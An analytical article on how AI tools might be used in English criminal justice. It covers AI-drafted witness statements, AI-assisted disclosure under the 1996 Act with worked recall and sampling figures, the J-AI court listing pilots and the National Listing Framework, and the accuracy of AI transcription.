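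The defence could find the discrepancy if it obtained that recording and someone watched it. Otherwise, the last chance to find it is at the trial. The neighbour may say under cross-examination that she never saw a hood, and the prosecution could lose an important part of its case after everyone has prepared for a hearing. But she may not correct her statement at all. Witnesses can read their statements before giving evidence, and if the trial is two or three years after the burglary, she may remember the statement better than she remembers the man.

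Police officers already cause some of these problems, because they often write statements for witnesses and tidy up hesitations. A tool working from a full recording might be more faithful than an officer working from brief notes. A fair test would have both produce statements from the same recorded interviews, then count the doubts each one removed and the details each one added. None of the trials in the table attempted this, though it would begin to address PROBabLE Futures' concern about the reliability of AI-generated evidence. In the meantime, a force that wanted to use these tools could record every account, keep the recording with the statement and stop the software from seeing the rest of the file.

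## Can AI find the evidence that must be disclosed to the defence?

If police recorded the neighbour's first account of the burglary, in which she hesitates over the colour of the jacket, the prosecution would probably rely on her signed statement instead of the recording. The recording would then be unused material, and the defence would learn about it only if the police kept it, listed it and described it well enough for someone to see why it mattered.

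Parliament set out these duties in the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, after several miscarriages of justice in which the prosecution had held back material. In July 2026 the Home Office published a government response explaining how the duties should work and how the government plans to change them.

### The duty, step by step

The police must first pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, including those that point away from the suspect. If the burglary suspect says he was at his sister's flat, they should try to find out whether he was. They must record and keep anything they come across that may have a bearing on the case, unless it could not affect the outcome.

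A disclosure officer then lists the unused material on a schedule, which the defence normally receives. Sensitive items, such as a document that would identify an informant, go on a separate schedule that is not given to the defence. Each entry needs enough detail for a prosecutor to decide whether to look at the item itself, and the officer must point out anything that may meet the disclosure test.

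The prosecutor then applies the test in section 3 of the Act. The defence must receive any material that "might reasonably be considered capable of undermining" the prosecution's case or of assisting the defence's. The words "capable of" set a low bar. The neighbour's hesitation could weaken her evidence, so the defence should have the recording, even though the hesitation does not show that the suspect is innocent. The test is also objective, so an officer who is certain of the suspect's guilt still has to ask what a reasonable person could make of the material. *Disclosure in the Digital Age* (Home Office, 2025), a review led by the barrister Jonathan Fisher KC, found that some officers were unsure about this.

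Prosecutors must keep reviewing the material as the case develops. The defence sets out what it disputes in a defence statement, which can change what matters. If the suspect says the neighbour mistook him for someone else, her doubt about the jacket matters. If he says the owner had told him to let himself in, the jacket hardly matters and his messages with the owner become important. The defence can also ask the judge to order disclosure of particular material under section 8 of the Act.

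All this relies on police and prosecutors looking at a case from the defence's side. The academic Hannah Quirk, quoted in The Justice Gap, a magazine about law and justice, described them as "culturally unsuited and ill-equipped" for this task. The magazine once reported that 81% of police schedules were wholly or partly inadequate. An AI tool could improve on that without being perfect.

### Too much to read

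When Parliament passed the Act, the papers in a case often fitted into one box. The largest investigation at the Serious Fraud Office now has 48 million documents, according to Fisher's report for the Home Office. An officer who read one a minute would need about 460 working years. The Home Office said when it announced its reforms that the average fraud case has over four million. Small cases have the same problem on a smaller scale, because the average home contains an estimated 7.4 digital devices. Around 20,000 devices may be waiting for police analysis at any time.

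Officers are supposed to write a description of every relevant item. In 2022/23, police spent about 532,000 hours building files and schedules for cases that the CPS then ended. Fisher calculated that this would occupy 306 officers full time, and people he spoke to thought the true figure was higher.

Failures of disclosure can put innocent people in prison. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible wrongful convictions, called non-disclosure the most frequent cause of such convictions in 2015/16, according to *Prosecution disclosure*. The Criminal Bar Association's *Monday Message 09.02.26* (2026) reports that Leveson's examples include the Judith Ward case and the Post Office Horizon scandal. In 1992, the Court of Appeal quashed Ward's conviction for a 1974 coach bombing. In the Horizon scandal, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters using evidence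 from faulty accounting software.

A disclosure failure can disrupt or end a trial even if it is discovered in time. If the neighbour's recording turns up on the second day, the judge may have to adjourn while the defence studies it, or the prosecution may decide that it can no longer prove its case. Fisher also heard of magistrates dismissing cases because nobody had dealt with disclosure at all.

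Disclosure failures have causes other than the volume of data. Ward's trial took place in 1974, long before police downloaded data from phones, and *Prosecution disclosure* lists reviews or evaluations of the subject from 2001, 2003, 2011 and 2012. Many people told Fisher that the police and other agencies placed too little value on disclosure work. Software can help an officer find an important message, but it does little if the officer then decides that the message doesn't matter.

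### What Fisher and Leveson proposed

Fisher consulted more than 200 people and made 45 recommendations in March 2025. He thought the Act was broadly sound and that the problems came from how it was applied. He considered giving the defence access to everything, known as handing over "the keys to the warehouse", so that the police would not have to guess what might help a defendant. He rejected this because it would require a different philosophy of justice, new data protection law and much more public money.

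Instead, he wanted the Code of Practice issued under the Act to let police and prosecutors use technology at each stage. He also recommended "metadata schedules", which list digital files by details the computer already holds, such as the date, sender and file type. Counsel's *Disclosure for the digital age* proposes making these schedules the default in cases with a lot of data and having judges order manual review only in exceptional cases. For the most complex cases, Fisher proposed an "Intensive Disclosure Regime", in which the prosecution would explain its software and search methods to the judge and the defence would have to say what it disagreed with.

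Leveson's disclosure chapter builds on this and makes ten more recommendations. A metadata schedule would list the recording of the neighbour only by its file name, date and length, while the AI summaries he proposes could mention that she was unsure about the jacket. He also wants the defence to be able to propose search terms and see the results.

His third main proposal is to abolish the "rebuttable presumption" that prosecutors should disclose certain types of material, such as records of 999 calls, which the Attorney General's guidelines have listed since 2020. Leveson argues that the defence therefore receives quantities of material that may not meet the legal test. The police would still have to list this material, but prosecutors would decide case by case whether to disclose it. The Criminal Bar Association understands the reasoning but worries that lawyers would then argue about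 the same material in front of a judge.

On 24 February 2026 Leveson told Law360 that no police officer, prosecutor or defence lawyer could go through all the data by hand. He said officers would have to search appropriately, and lawyers on both sides would have to know what questions to ask, "Because, if you don't, there is disaster." That could happen with or without AI. Some lawyers had told Law360 that they doubted whether prosecutors understood their own software. Leveson accepted that everyone would need training, but said they would have to "get on with it".

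### What the government accepted

The government responded to Fisher's recommendations and Leveson's disclosure chapter together on 14 July 2026, and left the rest of Leveson's review for a later response. Police Professional's *Home Office backs AI-assisted disclosure reforms to reduce police bureaucracy* (2026) reported that the government had accepted 35 of Fisher's 45 recommendations. This count is generous because it must include several that ministers accepted only in part or agreed to pilot.

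Ministers accepted the main recommendations on technology. They will amend the Code so that police and prosecutors can use technology to find relevant material, pick out what may meet the disclosure test and review the results. The Code will also allow metadata schedules. A new protocol will cover testing, record-keeping and human oversight of AI, and a new forum will agree how to measure the tools' accuracy and value for money. Ministers also agreed to buy police technology centrally and to state in the Attorney General's guidelines that the disclosure test is objective.

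They refused to merge the existing guidance into one document. They also rejected Fisher's idea of returning a defendant's own data without listing it, partly because this could mean copying whole devices when forces already have a backlog of devices. They were wary of letting police share unredacted files with the CPS for charging decisions, which they said would need "significant and unprecedented changes" to the law. Instead, they are supporting redaction software, which most forces already have for text, and looking for a less wasteful process. Leveson's simpler remedy of ending redaction before charge therefore seems unlikely to happen soon.

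Their answers to his ten disclosure recommendations were mostly favourable, but few were unconditional.

| Recommendation | Leveson's proposal | Ministers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | Abolish the rebuttable presumption | Accept in part, and wait for pilots |
| 82 | Guidance for defence lawyers when redaction fails | Leave it to the Law Society and Bar Council |
| 83 | Practical, scenario-based training | Accept the objective |
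| 84 | AI summaries for disclosure schedules | Accept with modifications, in phases after pilots |
| 85 | Serve the initial prosecution papers five days before the first hearing | See value in it, with some flexibility |
| 86 | AI summaries of those papers for court staff and others | Accept; a pilot is under way |
| 87 | Let the defence propose search terms | Accept the principle; the method needs more work |
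| 88 | Stop either side raising new issues at trial without good cause | See value in it, for disclosure issues only |
| 89 | More consistent practice in rape and sexual offence cases | Accept |
| 90 | Define which cases enter the Intensive Disclosure Regime | Explore a pilot of the regime |

The pilot that ministers mention under recommendation 86 is testing how AI can "support judicial decision making", which goes further than summarising papers for court staff.

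Ministers were right to hesitate over recommendation 81. Early results from Merseyside and Cheshire suggest that a simpler approach saves police and prosecutors time in domestic abuse cases, and another pilot in the South East is testing a shorter list of presumed items. But the government gave no figures, and a list of things to disclose is a useful protection when an officer is busy or inexperienced. Removing the list while introducing AI summaries would also make it hard to tell which change had caused a new mistake.

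Most of the change would come through the Code and the Attorney General's guidelines, although the Home Office described its plans as "legislating" to allow AI. The response contains neither a draft bill nor a date for the new Code. Recommendation 87 needs changes to court rules or practice directions, which ministers can only invite the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee and the Lady Chief Justice to make. Meanwhile, PoliceAI will pilot the summarising tools, with the aim of extending them to every force in 2027, so lawyers may well encounter the tools in live cases before they see the new rules.

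### Can evidence go unread?

Jake Eddison-Cook, a lawyer at Peters & Peters, wrote for SCL that the government had for the first time approved identifying material "without any human review". The text partly supports his claim.

Ministers accepted Fisher's recommendation 7, that there should be "no duty for every item of prosecution material to be manually reviewed". The government applies this to all three uses of technology, from finding relevant material to reviewing what may meet the disclosure test. Eddison-Cook is therefore right about individual items. The software could give a message on the suspect's phone a low score, and nobody would read it. The wording also appears to let a prosecutor disclose an item that nobody has read.

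But the Home Office response describes technology as an aid, not "a substitute for legal duties or professional judgment". AI-written schedules will need human oversight, and the agencies must test the tools in working conditions before adopting them widely. The idea of leaving some items unread is not completely new. Fisher found that the courts had already been adapting the old rules to digital material, and Eddison-Cook accepts that the Code is partly catching up with current practice.

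The prosecutor's judgement would still change. She cannot assess a message she has never seen, so she has to assess whether the search was good enough, which requires knowing how much it misses.

### How 95% can still miss the evidence that matters

Two measures describe how well a search works. Recall is the share of disclosable items that the tool finds. Precision is the share of the items it flags that are disclosable.

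Suppose the phones and cloud accounts in the burglary case contain 100,000 items, of which 500 are disclosable, and the tool has 95% recall and 20% precision. It finds 475 of the 500. Those 475 are a fifth of everything it flags, so it flags 2,375 items.

| | Disclosable | Not disclosable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 475 | 1,900 | 2,375 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 97,600 | 97,625 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

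At two minutes an item, an officer would need nearly two working years to read everything, but only about two weeks to read what the tool flagged. Four out of five flagged items are false alarms, but reading them would take only about 63 hours. The 25 missed items are more serious, because the defendant could be jailed if they are not disclosed.

An accuracy figure alone would hide this. The tool classifies 98% of the items correctly, but a tool that flagged nothing would score 99.5%, because 99,500 of the items are not disclosable. When ministers evaluate the pilots, they should publish the recall.

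Even recall gives every disclosable item equal weight. Most of the missing 25 might be near-duplicates of messages that the tool found, but one might be a voice note in which the owner tells the suspect to let himself in and take the television, which could end the case. A tool that works well on written English might also do badly on slang, photographs or voice notes, so it could miss nearly everything of one kind and still have an overall recall of 95%.

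The 500 can change too. If the defence statement says the suspect had permission, messages that looked irrelevant may become disclosable. Someone then has to run the search again for the new issue, and the recall measured for the old issue may no longer apply.

In a real case, nobody knows in advance that there are 500 disclosable items. The usual way to check for missed items is to have a person read a random sample of those the tool did not flag. Only about one in 3,900 of these is disclosable, so a sample of 1,000 would have roughly a 23% chance of containing even one. If the reviewer found none, as many as 290 or so disclosable items could still be missing, at the usual 95% confidence level, and recall could be as low as about 62%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 25 disclosable items the tool missed, the reviewer would have to read around 11,000 items, more than four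 times as many as the tool flagged.

Sampling works better if the reviewer also checks material where mistakes are likely, such as voice notes and items that scored just below the cut-off. If she finds one relevant voice note, she can listen to the rest. The police could also test the tool on closed cases where people had already reviewed all the material. That would measure recall directly, although the people would have missed some relevant items too.

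### What the evidence shows so far

Ministers published no recall figures with their response. One police trial suggests that AI can add to the work. PROBabLE Futures reports that an automatic transcription tool helped the police produce witness statements faster, but its errors and the corrections to them left prosecutors with more material to review for the schedules. If a draft of the neighbour's statement wrongly mentioned a hood, for example, the defence might want to see that draft.

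Civil courts have more experience. Parties there have negotiated search methods for more than a decade, and many use software that learns from lawyers' decisions about a first batch of documents and then ranks the rest. Burges Salmon's *The use of AI in disclosure* reports that, in a case involving Meta, the Competition Appeal Tribunal did not regard tools that rely heavily on AI as generally inappropriate, provided that people test and check them stringently. The tribunal thought AI would save significant time and money in many cases, but recognised Meta's doubts about whether language models could cope with so much material.

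This is good evidence that judges will accept AI review, but it does not measure how many documents the tools miss. Civil litigants can also usually agree how to share the risk of a missed document, and they don't face prison if they lose.

The tribunal also recognised that AI may change how much searching is proportionate. If criminal courts took the same view, defence lawyers could reasonably ask for searches that would be disproportionate today. That might make trials fairer, but it would use up some of the time AI saves.

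### Whether the defence can check the search

Eddison-Cook points out that a defence lawyer may now need to know how a tool was trained and what instructions the police gave it. Many legal aid firms lack the software, the expertise and the money to buy them. They also cannot safely paste the material into a public chatbot. According to DWF's *Less time, more tech*, an immigration tribunal has indicated that uploading confidential documents to one may put them in the public domain and destroy legal privilege.

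The government has offered the defence some help. Defence representatives will sit on part of the new technology forum, although the Home Office's announcement did not mention them. Under the Intensive Disclosure Regime, a judge could consider giving the defence access to the prosecution's software, but only in the most complex cases. Ministers have promised only to explore a pilot, and agree that legal aid should support early work on disclosure. A payment for such work before charge has existed since 2021, but few lawyers claim it.

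For an ordinary burglary, the most useful protection would be Leveson's recommendation on search terms, because it is cheap and the suspect knows things the police do not, such as the nickname he uses for the owner. But his lawyer has to choose the terms without seeing the material, and will rely on the schedule to know what exists. The Criminal Bar Association says that focused requests for disclosure depend on accurate summaries. If the AI summary of the neighbour's recording reads "witness describes man in navy jacket", the lawyer has little reason to ask for the recording.

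Fisher wanted an officer to certify in each case that any advanced technology had been set up correctly and used competently. After police and prosecutors raised concerns about personal certification, ministers preferred assurance across a whole organisation. Their preference is understandable, since few detectives could vouch for a language model. But assurance across a force can show only that a tool usually works, and would not reveal that it had missed, for example, the voice notes on a particular phone.

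That information would be better placed in the disclosure management document, in which the prosecution tells the defence and the judge how it is handling disclosure. Ministers agreed in principle to expand the document, and Fisher's list of additions includes the technology used and the steps taken to check it. If the prosecution also had to state how many unflagged items a person had read, how those items were chosen and what the person found, the defence could challenge a poor search without owning the software.

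## Can AI help decide when each case is heard?

Even after disclosure is complete, the burglary trial cannot start until a judge, a courtroom, a jury, barristers for both sides, the defendant and the neighbour are all available on the same day. Listing officers, who work for HMCTS, arrange most of this. They need a judge who is authorised to try the case, because only some judges can try murders or sexual offences. They must also take account of custody time limits, which restrict how long a defendant can be held in prison awaiting trial.

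The officers act for the Resident Judge, who is responsible for listing at each Crown Court centre. Judges control listing because the timing and priority of cases "directly affect the fairness of proceedings", according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Practice Direction on Listing in the Criminal Courts* (2026). A long delay can weaken a witness's memory, and a government that controlled the lists could put off a trial it found embarrassing. Judges may delegate routine decisions to staff but remain responsible for them. So although ministers can pay for a listing tool, judges decide how far to rely on it.

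### Why courts overbook

If a court lists only the burglary trial and the defendant pleads guilty that morning, the judge may have nothing to try for the next three days. Courts overbook to avoid such gaps, listing a second trial for the same room. But if both trials are ready, one has to wait. Barristers call a trial waiting for any free courtroom a "floater", and one queued behind a particular trial a "backer".

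Suppose the burglary is a floater. The neighbour takes a day off work, rereads her statement and sits in a waiting room until the afternoon, when an usher tells her that no courtroom has come free. She has lost a day's pay, and the new date may be months away. If she doesn't come back, the prosecution may have no case. The official figures count one ineffective trial, however many people were sent home. Being sent home is much worse for someone who had prepared to describe a rape in court. The courts minister, Sarah Sackman, said that "devastating delays and last-minute changes" had deepened the trauma of too many survivors, the Law Gazette reported.

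When a case is heard depends partly on where it is. Leveson found no consistent approach to listing across the country, and Lammy said that many victims saw it as a "postcode lottery". The Criminal Bar Association's *Consultation Criminal Courts Listing CBA Response* (2026) describes local rules on video appearances that sometimes conflict, and some courts where it is hard to get a prompt answer from a listing officer. The video rules matter because a barrister who can appear by video for a short hearing in one city doesn't have to abandon a trial in another.

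Courts have measured the length of trials in different ways. The Greater Manchester Crown Courts (2026) told barristers to estimate the time from swearing in the jury until it retires to consider its verdict. The new national rules also count the time the jury spends deliberating. A trial with five days in court and one day of deliberation would be a five-day trial under Manchester's protocol and a six-day trial under the national rules. If software combined the two kinds of estimate without correcting for this difference, its results would wrongly suggest that Manchester's barristers tend to underestimate how long trials take.

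### What Leveson recommended

Leveson's recommendation 92 calls for a national listing framework that could become a digital tool. He asked for a "definitive list" of the factors that affect priority and "an objective weighting" for each one. Recommendations 94 and 95, on AI for scheduling, follow from recommendation 92. His overview describes live dashboards and scheduling tools inside Common Platform, the courts' digital case system.

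It makes sense to settle the framework before introducing the AI tool, because a computer can apply a rule consistently only if someone has written it down. Until October 2026, each court had its own rules. But the pilots of the tool began about four months before the judges published their framework.

HMCTS has promised better scheduling before. In January 2021, it began piloting an earlier project at Oxford County Court, a civil court. HMCTS expected a clearer picture of court capacity to allow "data-driven decision-making". Five years later, Lammy said that local listing still relied on "basic spreadsheets".

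### The tool at Preston and Isleworth

In *We are calling time on the justice system of the past*, a speech at a Microsoft event on 24 February 2026, Lammy named the tool J-AI. It would estimate how long each case needs, flag cases that may need the court to step in, and find room for extra hearings. He described its inputs only as "all the information and data available to the judiciary". That could mean just the court's own records of past trials, or also case papers and barristers' availability, which would make the tool much more powerful.

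Lammy's written statement to Parliament describes a tool that informs listing officers, while in his speech he called J-AI an assistant for judges. Both could use it, since they make listing decisions together. Neither description mentions showing the forecasts to the prosecution and defence, who are often best placed to correct them. For instance, the defence may know that it no longer disputes the CCTV evidence, which could shorten the trial by a day.

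A single estimate of each trial's length would be of limited use. If the tool estimates three days for the burglary, the listing officer also needs to know how likely the trial is to run into a fourth. She might safely list another trial for that day if the chance is one in ten, but probably not if it is four in ten.

The tool draws on scheduling work in the NHS. The Ministry of Justice describes software that uses live data on staff availability, operating theatres and patients' priority to plan surgery, and revises the plan when someone cancels. The comparison with courts is reasonable because courtrooms are scarce, like operating theatres, judges need the right authorisation, as surgeons need the right specialism, and both the courts and the NHS have to decide who can wait.

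Success in scheduling hospital operations is a good reason to run a pilot in the courts, but weak evidence that AI scheduling will work there. A hospital employs most of the people it needs for an operation, while a trial depends on self-employed barristers, members of the public and a defendant who may be in a distant prison. Patients also usually want their operations to happen, whereas a guilty defendant may hope that the trial never does, and can end it on the morning it is due to start by pleading guilty.

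Sackman told a conference that she had "had a play around on the tool" and found it "seriously exciting", according to the Law Gazette. At the same conference, the Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, said such tools, if successful, could help predict which trials would overrun, finish early or be ineffective, and might later identify cases that deserved priority. But she insisted that judges would continue to make listing decisions.

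Sackman (2026) said in a written answer on 9 March, *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, that HMCTS would judge the pilot on administrative effort, the timeliness and consistency of listing, accuracy and the need to redo work, the use of court capacity, and the views of staff and judges. These measures are sensible, but none directly counts the witnesses who came to court for nothing. A court could use its rooms more fully by overbooking more, and the evaluation might record that as an improvement. HMCTS should report how many trials were ready but had no courtroom, alongside how many hours courtrooms stood empty.

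The timing of the evaluation is also a weakness, because outsiders might not see the evidence until after the decision on wider use. Sackman said that findings from the pilot would inform that decision, but she expected to publish an evaluation only if the work went ahead. Staff and judges oversee the pilots, and she likewise promised "robust processes" for finding, challenging and correcting errors as part of any work to expand the tools.

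No results from the Preston or Isleworth pilots appear to be public. In June 2026, the Ministry of Justice's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* said judges were "already planning" to use an AI tool to find cases that were ready for trial and group similar hearings. In July, the Judiciary of England and Wales was still working with HMCTS "to explore the use of AI" in listing.

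### The judges' framework

The judges published the National Listing Framework on 6 July 2026, and it took effect on 1 October. Its central principle is that a case's priority depends on the human impact of delay. Judges must consider how seriously delay would harm the people involved and the fairness of the trial. In doing so, they must take account of the seriousness of the offence, whether the defendant is in custody, whether anyone involved is a child or vulnerable, and how delay would affect the evidence. Efficient use of courtrooms and the availability of a particular barrister are secondary.

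At the plea and trial preparation hearing, the judge puts each case into one of seven tiers. The tier helps determine whether the trial gets a Fixed Date or a Flexible Date. The court gives a Fixed Date when it is highly confident of having a judge and a room, and a Flexible Date when it reasonably expects to find a slot for the trial within a period of up to a week.

| Tier | Cases | Usual listing |
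|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any death, or a highly vulnerable person for whom delay would have an exceptional impact | Fixed |
| 2 | Evidence that depends on lay witnesses' memories or may deteriorate, a person whom delay would make less able to take part, a witness from abroad, significant disputed expert evidence, or a trial of more than five days | Fixed |
| 3 | Other cases with lay witnesses | Flexible |
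| 4 | Mainly police or documentary evidence, or a case suited to a shorter trial | Flexible |
| 5 to 7 | High Court judge cases, terrorism and economic crime | Fixed |

The framework also gives every Crown Court the same timetable before a trial. Four weeks before the trial week, the court publishes an Advance List of the trials it plans to hear. In the third week before, court staff meet the CPS and the Witness Care Unit, which looks after prosecution witnesses, to check that the trials are ready. Defence lawyers can send in their views, and the court may let them attend. Two weeks before, the court publishes a Firm List.

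In recommendation 116, Leveson had asked for something slightly different, a national rollout of the Final Review Hearings that Liverpool Crown Court had piloted. The judges responded by pointing to the new timetable. A staff meeting saves a judge's time, but at a hearing the judge can ask both sides directly why something is missing.

Courts may still overbook, though they may no longer use the terms "floater" and "backer". Before overbooking, they must consider how everyone involved would be affected if a case doesn't get a courtroom. They must also tell the parties what kind of listing they have and try to settle in advance which trial will go ahead. If a trial can't go ahead for lack of court time, it must go back to a judge, who considers giving it higher priority or a Fixed Date.

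Local differences in listing will take time to disappear. Each Crown Court has until the start of April 2027 to submit its own listing plan and until July to publish the approved version. Courts may also choose between two kinds of Flexible Date, a named day that might slip by a day or two and a window of up to a week.

### What a computer could work out

Software could apply some of the framework straight away, without AI. A case involving a death goes into Tier 1. A trial estimate of six days puts a case in at least Tier 2, and where several tiers fit, the highest applies unless the case belongs in Tiers 5 to 7. Such software could also warn staff when a custody time limit was approaching, or when the only free judge was not authorised to try sexual offences.

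Other parts of the framework need judgement. A frightened witness may be vulnerable, but the case belongs in Tier 1 only if delay would have an exceptional effect on the witness or on the fairness of the trial. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Guidance on Listing Decisions at the Plea and Trial Preparation Hearing* (2026) warns judges not to use Tier 1 merely because a case involves a sexual offence or a traumatised complainant. It also tells them to test the lawyers' estimates of trial length, so a judge may need to check even the six-day figure before a program relies on it.

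Some cases are harder to classify than they look. The burglary trial depends on the neighbour's memory of a man in a dark jacket. A program would put it in Tier 2 and give it a Fixed Date, because evidence that "depends on the recollection of lay witnesses" is enough for that tier. But Tier 3 is for cases with lay witnesses where delay would do less harm, and nearly every such witness gives evidence from memory, so Tier 3 will be almost empty if courts apply the Tier 2 test literally. If they instead consider how much harm delay would do, two judges could reasonably put the burglary in different tiers. The senior judges will need to settle this before anyone can turn the tiers into reliable code.

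The framework also stops short of recommendation 92 because it has no numerical weights and its list of factors ends with "any other circumstance likely to increase the human impact of delay". A computer can sort cases into tiers, but the framework has no rule for ranking two Tier 2 cases, such as one with a defendant who has spent months in prison and one with a witness whose health is failing. The judges' official response presents the framework as their answer to the recommendation without mentioning the missing weights.

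The judges had good reason to leave the weights out. Any figure equating months in custody with a deteriorating witness would be arbitrary, and people would trust it too much. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for Practitioners* (2026) says that priority is not an automatic "bumping" system, even for a case in a higher tier, and that a judge who has to move one trial for another must compare the effects on both. Software could help by setting out the relevant facts of both cases side by side.

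### How better forecasts would help

Forecasts are most useful when a court decides which trials to overbook together. If a court lists two trials for one courtroom and each has a 50% chance of being ready, exactly one will be ready half the time. Both will be ready a quarter of the time, so one set of witnesses goes home, and in the remaining quarter neither will be ready and the room stands empty.

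If the court can pair a trial that has a 90% chance of being ready with one that has a 10% chance, the likely trial goes ahead alone 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and the unlikely one 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

| Pair of trials | Exactly one ready | Both ready | Neither ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% and 10% | 82% | 9% | 9% |

With good forecasts, a court can get this improvement using the same cases, judges and rooms. Suppose half of its trials have a 90% chance of being ready and half have a 10% chance, but nobody can tell which are which. Every trial then seems to have a 50% chance, and if the court pairs trials at random, half of the pairs will have exactly one ready trial. Good forecasts would let it pair each likely trial with an unlikely one, which would raise that share to 82%.

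The gain depends on accurate forecasts. If the trials labelled 90% and 10% really have 70% and 30% chances of being ready, exactly one will be ready only 58% of the time, and most of the gain is lost. The calculation also assumes that whatever stops one trial doesn't affect the other, but one late prison van can delay two defendants.

An experienced listing officer can already make some of these guesses, so the fair test is how much the tool improves her pairings. If she can already tell most of the likely trials from the unlikely ones, the tool will add much less than 32 percentage points.

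The reason for a 10% forecast matters too. If the defendant will probably plead guilty, overbooking the trial is sensible. If the prosecution hasn't served its expert report, someone should chase the report instead, because the framework forbids courts to list trials they don't expect to be ready in time. J-AI's flags for cases that need attention may therefore help more than clever pairing, especially if they appear before the meeting in the third week before trial.

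Judges will need some forecast of this kind even though Leveson warned against predictive tools, because they have to consider "the likelihood of cases being ineffective or resolving before trial" before overbooking. The framework also lets them set up Short Trial Courts for cases with a realistic prospect of ending without a full trial, and list those cases earlier than their tier would suggest. In these courts, a forecast that a defendant will plead guilty could bring the hearing forward instead of making its date less secure.

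### What forecasts cannot fix

Suppose J-AI correctly gives the burglary trial a 90% chance of going ahead on Monday. On Friday, the defence barrister's trial in another city overruns, and he will not be free until Wednesday. Under the framework, his absence does not normally justify a new date if another barrister can reasonably take over without unfairness. But the replacement needs time to read the case and meet the client, and even if the court knows about the problem, there may be nobody available.

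If a better forecast had shown that the other court's trial was likely to overrun, someone might have noticed the clash weeks earlier. The tool would need to cover both courts and have a record of which barristers were in each trial. A pilot at two courts about 200 miles apart can reveal little about this benefit.

A tool that covered several courts could also help move cases between them. Leveson wants courts to do this more readily, and the framework now lets neighbouring courts pool their capacity. Listing staff can arrange most transfers of Tier 3 and Tier 4 cases within the same region, while Tier 1 and Tier 2 cases need the approval of the Resident Judges at both courts. Software could find an empty courtroom 30 miles away in seconds, but a judge or listing officer would still need to check who had to travel, since someone without a car might not be able to get there.

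Forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they are made. Nobody can know now whether a witness in a trial listed for 2030 will be ill or a barrister will have left criminal practice. A tool could still estimate the length of a distant trial from the number of witnesses and the kind of evidence, but its forecasts of whether the trial will go ahead are likely to be much more useful in the month before it is due to start.

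### Old priorities in the data

J-AI may have to learn from the records of years when each court listed cases in its own way. Suppose one court used to list drug cases as floaters. Many never got a courtroom, and the court recorded them as ineffective. A tool trained on those records might predict that drug trials often don't go ahead and recommend overbooking them. More would then not go ahead for lack of a courtroom, and the new records would seem to confirm the prediction.

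The remedy is to separate trials that were not ready from those that were ready but that the court could not fit in, since only the first kind provides information about the case itself. The framework requires courts to monitor why trials are ineffective, and the Senior Presiding Judge, who oversees listing nationally, can now order courts and lawyers to supply information in a standard form. Both should make this easier in future, but neither will correct old records that gave the wrong reason or none.

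Reform will also make some of the old data less relevant. Lammy cited a prediction that trials without a jury in the proposed Bench Division would take at least 20% less time, so a tool trained on jury trials would probably set aside too many days for them. The priority tiers are also new, and the judges have decided to give each existing case a tier only when it next comes before a judge. For some time, the tool will have little data on how cases in each tier turn out.

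Even if the old data were corrected, the tool could still introduce new priorities. If it is used to fill empty courtrooms, it will tend to favour short cases that are ready, such as those with only police witnesses, because they fit easily into gaps. "Blitz courts", which hear many similar cases over a short period, already bring some cases forward in this way. The first ones planned for London, from April 2026, were to hear cases of assault on emergency workers, and later ones might cover drug possession and commercial burglary.

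Hearing easy cases quickly is worthwhile when the courtroom would otherwise be empty. But if those cases take time that a longer Tier 2 trial could have used, the people most harmed by delay would wait longer even as the courts completed more cases. HMCTS could check for this by publishing average waits for each tier, at the pilot courts and at similar courts without the tool.

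## Are AI transcripts and interpreting accurate enough for court?

The magistrates might have kept the burglary case and convicted the defendant themselves. When Leveson reported, a defendant in that position could insist on a complete rehearing in the Crown Court, where the neighbour would have to give her evidence again. Magistrates' courts didn't record their hearings, so the Crown Court judge had no recording of the first hearing to check.

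In Part I, Leveson recommended recording every trial and sentencing hearing in the magistrates' courts, as the Crown Court already does. A defendant would need the Crown Court's permission to appeal, and could appeal only on a point of law. The judge would read a transcript of the relevant part of the hearing instead of listening to the witnesses again. AI would produce that transcript "subject to quality safeguards", but Part I sets no standard of accuracy.

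The courts would need few of these transcripts. Defendants appealed in only about 0.4% of magistrates' cases at the end of 2024, and many appeals would depend on a single ruling or piece of legal advice.

Typing up recordings by hand is slow. *Police transcription* (2025), by the House of Lords Public Services Committee, includes figures for police interviews from James Tompkinson, a linguist at the University of York. One force had 14 full-time transcribers who produced 80 to 90 records a week, or about six each. Another force's transcribers produced about four each, and some of these records are partly summaries. Leveson's argument that AI transcripts would be faster and cheaper is therefore plausible, but it is less clear whether they would be accurate enough.

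### One wrong word

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. An hour of speech at 130 words a minute contains about 7,800 words, so a 5% error rate means about 390 errors.

Suppose the burglary suspect refused to answer police questions, and the legal adviser told the magistrates, "You must not hold his silence against him." If the software writes "now" instead of "not", the transcript shows the adviser giving the opposite instruction, which could be grounds for an appeal. Yet if the advice was 1,000 words long and this was the only mistake, the word error rate is 0.1%. If the software had instead left out 30 "ums", the error rate would be 3%, but the omissions would do no harm.

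Tompkinson told the Public Services Committee that the measure is flawed because it treats all words alike. He was wary of any claim that a system is "90-whatever per cent accurate", since the figure depends on the speakers, the recording and what counts as an error. He said Zoom's software struggles with his voice, and he worried about people who have regional accents or speak English as a second language.

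The wrong word is also hard to spot, because "now" makes sense on the page. Tompkinson warned that a plausible transcript can make people think they hear words that nobody said. Helen Fraser, who studies police transcripts at the University of Melbourne, said people notice far fewer errors than we expect, and advised always playing the recording, even when there is a transcript. In an appeal, the lawyers on both sides could listen to the disputed passage in a few minutes, preferably before reading the transcript.

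Human transcription has problems too. Kate Haworth, a linguist and former barrister, told the same committee that there were no national standards for transcribing police interviews. In one force, transcribers sent their records to officers to check, but the officers thought the transcribers were responsible for checking them, so nobody may have done it. AI might be more consistent, but the courts would still have to decide who should check the transcripts.

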